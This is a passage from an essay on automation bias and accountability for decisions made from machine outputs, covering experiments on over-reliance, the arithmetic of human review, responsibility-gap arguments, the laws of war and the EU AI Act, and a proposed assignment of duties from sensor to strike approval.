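*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the machine is.

Some obvious remedies of the first kind have failed. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction made a difference. Telling the students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not clearly help. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check.

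A more recent experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, also had some success. Participants classified images of tissue with an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. People in such experiments tend to keep making the AI's mistake after the researchers remove the AI, but a warning about AI errors reduced this tendency.

Making people accountable has had mixed results. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered warning signs that had never appeared, much as members of the *Vincennes* crew remembered a descent that had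 not happened.

A related idea is to ask people to explain their choices. Tossell and colleagues had their cadets explain in writing each choice they made after receiving advice, and about half still changed their minds. The study had no comparison group that skipped the explanations, so we can't tell whether writing them made the cadets more careful.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest delaying the machine's advice until people have thought for themselves, or giving it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance when people planned healthy meals. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Delaying the advice may reduce over-reliance, but it clearly does not eliminate it.

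Showing people how confident a machine is can help if they use the information. In a test of screens for cybersecurity analysts, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 42% of those who saw only a confidence score said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details. A display that mixed several kinds of explanation led to more justified changes of mind, at 23%. Novices sometimes uncritically accepted explanations written in fluent prose. According to research reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent blind acceptance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

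In the Israeli experiments, explanations also made people less reluctant to rely on AI, which is an improvement only if the AI's advice is correct.

Another option is to let the machine handle clear cases and send people only the uncertain ones. This is promising in face matching because the algorithm's errors cluster near the threshold. It would not have helped in Minab if the system treated the old label as certain.

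### What a short experiment leaves out

Most of these participants were students or members of the public who had minutes to learn a job that soldiers and doctors practise for years. The results for cadets and radiologists suggest that training reduces over-reliance, so the reversal rates in Holbrook's experiments are probably a poor estimate for a trained drone crew. No lives depended on the participants' decisions, and real danger might make people either more careful or more eager to leave the decision to the machine.

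The machines were also wrong much more often than most organisations would tolerate. Rare errors may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A short session also leaves little time for boredom or exhaustion. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that tired people became more confident in their false alarms in an experiment on detecting undersea threats.

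Experiments also usually isolate one person and one piece of advice. In Uruzgan, analysts raised doubts that never reached the commander. A test of individual judgement cannot reproduce that failure.

### Does a human check restore neutrality?

Many rules on AI require a person to approve its output, partly in the hope that the person will remove the machine's errors and biases. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *d* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is

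*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*.

If a machine is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct outputs, the error rate rises to 7.75%. The review may still be worthwhile if the mistakes it adds are less harmful than the ones it prevents, as when an officer wrongly spares a legitimate target. Weighing these harms is a judgement about inductive risk, so the review brings in the reviewer's values and cannot make the decision value-free.

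Human review doesn't necessarily make errors more equal either. In the British test of police face searches, false matches at a threshold of 0.8 were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. A reviewer who caught half the false matches in each group would halve both rates but leave that ratio unchanged. The ratio could grow, because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces of another race. Naser and colleagues used only white faces to avoid this effect.

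A reviewer is even less able to restore what a system has left out. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes two problems. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the other, the system filters out alternatives before the commander sees them, so the commander may carefully review every item on the screen and never learn what is missing.

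Reviewers can correct a machine when they have separate evidence, time to look at it and a reason to look. Evidence alone is not enough, since Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen and often did not use them. An organisation can mix known errors into training exercises to find out how many its reviewers catch, much as Chadwick secretly gave Pettersson's assistants runs with no particles to see.

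## Who answers for a decision made on a machine's picture

After a wrongful arrest or a mistaken strike, the person who gave the order can truthfully say that other people made the picture. Engineers chose the sensor, someone set the threshold, and someone else maintained the database. The person who gave the order may offer this as an excuse, but it may also be a reason to question more people.

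Haraway thinks the human choices behind a sensor's picture are a reason to question more people. She calls knowledge that seems to come from nowhere in particular "irresponsible", which she defines as "unable to be called into account". Once people know that somebody chose where a sensor looked and what it recorded, they can ask that person to justify the choice. In her view, objectivity lets people "become answerable for what we learn how to see", so whoever reads the picture is answerable too.

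When many people shape a machine's picture, they may all escape blame for decisions based on it. Radeljić argues that when software contributes to a killing, its designers, the data engineers, the military controllers and the political leaders may each be responsible for only part of the decision. "Shared but diffused responsibility" then becomes a way to evade blame, and a state can call the deaths an algorithm's error. In Gaza, by contrast, the Israeli military insists that its analysts and commanders make every decision. That assigns responsibility to people, but it doesn't show that they had the time and information to exercise it.

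Whether a bad picture excuses the person who relied on it depends on what they could have known and done. Devitt (2022), who researches military AI at the University of Queensland, says people deserve blame for a harm only if they contributed significantly to it and their conduct was faulty. They must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Ignorance is an excuse unless people kept themselves ignorant. By this test, a nurse who trusts an oximeter that reads four points too high has a good excuse, because nothing on the display reveals the error. The air-warfare adviser on the *Vincennes* has a weaker one, because the correct altitude was on the read-out in front of him.

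### Is there a responsibility gap?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody may be to blame. Matthias starts from the usual practice of holding the operator responsible if a machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither can predict. Matthias concludes that it would be unfair to hold either responsible, so society must give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

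Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous weapon. Since he thinks a just war requires someone who can be held responsible, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

Both arguments assume that the machine can't bear the blame, which *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes. Even if a machine could be blameworthy in some sense, blaming it would not compensate anyone or correct a database.

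The arguments are weaker for decision-support systems, because a person approves the result. The arguments also depend on the machine's behaviour being unpredictable, and many of the failures in earlier cases were predictable. Anyone who runs a target database knows that buildings change use, and anyone who lowers a face-recognition threshold can expect more false matches. Unpredictability matters more for software such as Lavender, which learned its own signs of militancy. But the officers who reportedly used it knew that it made mistakes and had an estimate of its error rate.

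*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, distinguishes three kinds of gap. In a culpability gap, there is nobody others can legitimately blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain why they made the decision. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The Minab school strike looks most like the third, because an analyst noticed the school in 2019 but apparently nobody made sure the correction reached the target database. Investigators might still find someone to blame, but too late to protect the children.

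*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using an autonomous system doesn't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the real difficulty is the large number of responsible people rather than a gap.

Kiener's argument starts with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous to tell the child's parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer, which might be only an explanation, an acknowledgement or an apology. In general, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The engineers, testers, regulators and users of a self-driving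 lorry could all meet both conditions.

Kiener takes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman the point that responsibility does not divide into smaller shares as more people become involved. A person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. If two assassins each fire a bullet that would have killed the victim on its own, neither can use the other as an excuse. If both bullets were needed, theories of causation differ on whether each assassin is more or less responsible than in the first case, but Kiener says both must still answer for the killing.

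This is a good reply to the officer who says that somebody else made the picture. However, Kiener acknowledges that holding everyone answerable is impractical when there are many people, and that singling out a few seems arbitrary. He also sets aside responsibility for omissions, which is a serious limitation here because so many of the failures were omissions. In Uruzgan the drone crew did not pass on a screener's objection, and in Kabul there is no sign that anyone checked the number plate.

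Clear duties would help with both difficulties. If a named official has the job of correcting a record, investigators can treat the failure to correct it as that official's omission. They also have a principled reason to start with the people who failed to do their jobs. Kiener's own account depends on obligations that come with a role, but an organisation has to define its roles before anyone can rely on those obligations.

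### When the nearest person takes the blame

Without clear duties, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. She coined the term for cases where people blame an operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in business, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

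Devitt's main example is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software kept changing its classification of her. It identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the crash and "other" 1.5 seconds before, and it sounded an alert with a fifth of a second left. Engineers had made the safety settings less sensitive because test drivers found them distracting. Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, so the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking at her phone, had nobody to help her stay alert.

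Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Devitt is wrong to say that a judge found her solely liable, but right that Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. Researchers have known since they studied radar operators in the 1940s that attention wanders when people rarely have to intervene in a system. Vasquez still deserved some of the blame, because she could have put her phone away. The crumple zone idea is most useful as a warning against ending an inquiry once someone has found an inattentive operator.

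Devitt calls well-meaning people in such positions "cooked apples", as opposed to "bad apples", who intend harm. They may feel that nothing they do matters, or suffer moral injury, the distress of believing they have taken part in something wrong. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, so it can't be assumed that remote killing traumatises everyone who does it.

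The crumple zone fits the military cases only partly. Devitt applies it to the Kunduz hospital attack, after which the US military disciplined the gunship's crew and the special forces team on the ground, but also a general. After the Kabul strike it disciplined nobody, and after the *Vincennes* shooting it withdrew its only letter of censure. For the families of people killed by mistake, the more common problem seems to be that no individual faces serious consequences.

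The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt draws on, offers a better explanation of many of these cases. She separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that follow regularly from an army's rules, training and procedures. Armies often call these systemic deaths accidents, which makes them seem unavoidable. Crawford would hold the military responsible as an organisation. Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot feel guilt, but it can pay compensation and change its rules, as Detroit did after Robert Williams's arrest.

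### Whose judgement was it?

Even if investigators know whom to blame, the decision may not reflect the judgement of the person who made it. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, calls this an attributability gap and gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who must choose one person from many applicants. If she read every application herself, the choice would reflect what she values, such as specialist skills or a diverse team. Instead she follows a program's ranking without knowing how it weighs experience against education. Susan formally makes the decision, but it partly expresses values she has never endorsed.

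The gap remains even if the ranking has no factual errors and the program shares Susan's values, because she doesn't know that it shares them. Zeiser suggests showing users which values the system contains so that they can endorse or reject them, or letting users adjust the system to match their own.

Zeiser argues that even software that only describes, leaving every recommendation to people, contains values, for the reasons Rudner and Douglas gave in the debate on inductive risk. Someone had to decide what to measure, which data to use and how to define the target. An officer in Gaza who approved a name because of its Lavender score was also accepting, perhaps unknowingly, somebody else's definition of a Hamas operative.

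Zeiser admits that nobody can avoid relying on other people's judgements, and that ownership of a decision comes in degrees. The gap also excuses people only up to a point. Zeiser notes that how carefully people check a claim before acting on it reveals something about their values. An officer who kills because of a score without asking what it means owns the choice not to ask, though perhaps not the program's definition of a militant.

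The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for when people really control such a system. Zeiser summarizes "meaningful human control" as having two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain to understand the system well enough and be willing to take responsibility for how it performs.

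This test is stricter than asking whether a person was "in the loop". An officer who approves each target in 20 seconds is in the loop, but the system fails the tracking condition if evidence that the target is a civilian would not change the outcome. The English motorway cameras briefly failed it too, because they could flag a driver who was obeying the sign. Zeiser objects that the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A system could follow a commander's bad reasons, so the test needs an outside standard. In war, the law supplies part of that standard.

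### What the laws of war require

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on doubt and verification. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if the person's status is in doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places such as homes and schools. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If they learn that it is, they must call off or postpone the strike.

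More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so it did not bind the attackers in Uruzgan, Kabul, Gaza or Minab. Customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding, applies to them anyway. It includes the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains in its analysis of the Minab strike.

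The presumption of civilian status has been more controversial. The US Defense Department used to deny that it was part of customary law. In 2023 the department revised its *Law of War Manual* and now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Under the manual, being a military-aged male is not enough alone to make someone a target, which on paper rules out the reasoning behind the label in Uruzgan.

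None of these rules gives a number for how much doubt is too much. The American manual permits attacks even when commanders "have some doubt". When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. Some tolerance for doubt is unavoidable, because commanders are almost never certain. But this leaves the judgement about inductive risk to commanders, and a commander who sees "90%" on a screen needs to know what the figure refers to.

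"Feasible" is also a flexible term, which states commonly take to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has argued that armies with better technology may therefore have a heavier duty of care. If an army can compare an old target record with a recent satellite image, it is harder to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

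However, better sensors can make the duty look easier to satisfy than it is. The American manual lists visual identification by surveillance aircraft as one way to verify a target. This is a real check when the suspicion came from another source, such as an informant, but rewatching the video that raised the suspicion adds little. The Israeli strike on the four boys on the Gaza beach had this weakness.

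### Honest mistakes and old databases

The law generally judges commanders by what they knew or should have known at the time, not by what others learned later. In the classic case, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered the destruction of homes and other property in northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not, but an American tribunal acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the danger had seemed urgent to him when he gave the order.

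Lawyers often sum up the excuse as an "honest and reasonable" mistake. A mistake is honest if the commander believed that the target was military, and reasonable if a careful commander with the same information and time could have believed it. If a drone crew sincerely sees weapons in every bundle, its mistakes are honest but not reasonable.

An unreasonable mistake is not necessarily a crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, most war crimes require intent and knowledge, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them. Human Rights Watch applies a broader standard, under which serious violations committed recklessly can also be war crimes. It wants investigators to establish what those responsible for the Minab strike knew, or should have known, about the school.

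A state can break the law even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. Human Rights Watch argues that the United States did so in Minab by failing to take all feasible precautions. If so, it would owe compensation and other redress. Military inquiries often concentrate on whether to prosecute someone, but the finding that nobody acted criminally in Kabul could not, by itself, settle whether the organisation had checked enough.

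The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closest precedent for whether a commander may rely on a database. The prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a committee review NATO's campaign. The committee concluded that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to charge senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong information. But it said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. The CIA, which had supplied the wrong target, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

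Commanders may therefore rely on a database within limits. Nobody can verify a thousand records in a day, and requiring it would make most large operations impossible. Devitt cites a legal argument that responsible commanders must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons they use. The same should apply to the records they use to choose targets. A commander can reasonably trust a recent record from an agency that regularly checks its entries, but not one that carries a warning that it is badly out of date. If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders bypassed such a warning before the Minab strike, those commanders would have difficulty defending their mistake as reasonable.

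### Human oversight in European law

European civilian law deals more directly with the person at the screen. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. It leaves open how much a human has to contribute, so a quick signature might seem enough.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, hiring and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, which the article calls automation bias. Experiments on machine advice suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard, so the power to override, and the time to use it, probably matter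 more.

The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from certain face recognition systems before anyone acts on it. European or national law can lift this requirement for the police if it would be disproportionate. A second reviewer helps, but the same resemblance may mislead both reviewers if they only compare the same two faces. The Act also forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search of recorded images. Police would therefore need some of the independent evidence that was missing when Detroit police arrested Williams.

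Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company in Europe could therefore face stricter design rules for a program that ranks job applicants than for one that ranks people as bombing targets. Military systems remain subject to the laws of war, but those laws contain few rules on screen design.

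### What the UN talks cover

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Its mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

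Decision-support tools mostly fall outside these talks, in which states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The group's draft text describes an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without human intervention in those tasks. Lavender and Maven do not fit that description if an officer approves each strike, even with a single mouse click.

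The UN General Assembly opened a broader discussion in December 2024 with a resolution on AI in the military domain. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked states for their views on uses other than autonomous weapons, which can include decision support. But such resolutions do not bind states, and this one set no standards for how long a person must spend reviewing a target or what they must check.

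### Duties from the sensor to the approval

The general duty to verify would be easier to enforce if somebody were responsible for each step between the world and the decision. The following scheme is one way to divide the work:

| Step | Who should answer for it | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | The agency that chooses the site or flight path | State which places and times the sensor did not cover |
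| Signal | The manufacturer | State the conditions in which the sensor fails, and report faults |
| Calibration | The manufacturer, with an independent tester | Publish error rates for different groups and conditions |
| Threshold | The head of the police force, hospital or command | Give written reasons for the threshold, and record every change |
| Category | The official who sets the policy | Define each label, and allow "unknown" |
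| Stored record | A named custodian | Date each entry, set an expiry date and act on corrections |
| Display | The software supplier and the buyer | Show the age and source of each item, and list the checks the software does not do |
| Interpretation | The analysts and their supervisor | Separate what they saw from what they inferred, and log dissent |
| Approval | The official or commander who decides | Look for independent evidence, read the dissent and keep the footage |

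Each duty belongs to whoever can perform it most easily. Testing an oximeter on 150 people is the manufacturer's job, since a nurse can't do it, and updating a database before a flight is its custodian's job, since the pilot can't do it in the air. The person who approves the decision has to know whether the others have done their jobs, but doesn't have to repeat their work.

Naming one person for each duty can also work better than asking everybody to be careful. Suppose, for illustration, that one careful reviewer misses 20% of errors, but two reviewers who each assume the other is checking miss 60% each. Even if their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so adding a second reviewer can make the check worse.

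HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a sensor manufacturer and a German research institute, calls for monitoring, auditing and logging so that people can establish who is responsible for an error. In one of its scenarios, software on a submarine cannot classify a boat as military or civilian and alerts the operator that human help is needed. A heat map then shows that a harpoon on board made the software rate the boat as more likely to be military, and the operator can see that it is a fishing boat.

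This is a designer's illustration, not a test with real crews, and its warning appears only because the software has low confidence. If the database had labelled the boat as military with high confidence, there might have been no warning. A display should therefore show a label's age and source as well as a confidence score. People using the software should also know which checks it leaves to them. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but its maker, Palantir, denies responsibility for finding such deficiencies.

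Logging dissent is useful only if the log reaches the person who decides. In the Uruzgan case, the screener wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking anyone, but the message got no further than Nevada. A simple rule would bar anyone from approving a strike until they have seen every unresolved objection in its original words. The log should also protect those who object, because analysts will write less if supervisors use it mainly to find someone to punish.

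If the footage and chat records are kept, investigators can trace the decision back step by step, as Norton describes for scientific disputes. The records should cover the hours before the strike, and they should include successful strikes so that investigators can compare them with the failures. An outside body should hold a copy, since the unit under investigation has an interest in what the records show.

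Organisations can also test beforehand whether the person making the final decision will have a real choice. Devitt proposes interview questions for operators, such as when they felt free to apply their own judgement, when they felt capable of deciding and when they stopped feeling responsible. The answers could reveal, before anyone is killed, that a reviewer feels like a formality. But interviews only record how operators feel, and a confident operator may still be wrong, so interviews cannot replace exercises with planted errors.

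### Cost, secrecy and speed

Updating thousands of records under such a scheme would take analysts away from other work, and most checks would find nothing wrong. But the benefit can be roughly estimated from the earlier illustration for Minab. If 2% of 1,000 old labels are wrong, and a half-hour check catches nine out of ten of those, 500 hours of work would prevent strikes on 18 civilian sites, at about 28 hours each. That much of an analyst's time costs little compared with a missile, and destroying a school is a far greater loss. The duty can also be lighter where mistakes do less harm. Speed cameras don't need as much scrutiny as target lists, although the English cameras needed more than they got.

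The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. If an army published its exact thresholds or its sensors' blind spots, enemies could use them to hide, and criminals could do the same with information from the police. Some information therefore has to stay secret, but cleared inspectors, judges and legislators outside the unit could examine the thresholds, while the public saw overall error rates and the number of mistaken strikes. An enemy would gain little from learning what share of an army's ten-year-old records turned out to be wrong. Britain published its face recognition test with results at each threshold, which shows that some agencies can release more than they usually do.

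The hardest objection to the scheme is that it may take too long in an emergency. The crew of the *Vincennes* had minutes to decide, and a crew defending against a missile may have seconds. The American manual states that the law doesn't stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". Most of the scheme's duties, however, come before the emergency. Engineers can state a sensor's limits when they deliver it, and a custodian can date a record years before anyone uses it. When a crew has to decide, reading a visible date takes no longer than reading a label.

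When a person really has no time to check, the organisation should say so and stop describing the approval as a human safeguard. The main responsibility then moves to those who wrote the rules, chose the default label and set the pace. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, commanders should have to explain in writing why the strike could not wait for a half-hour check.
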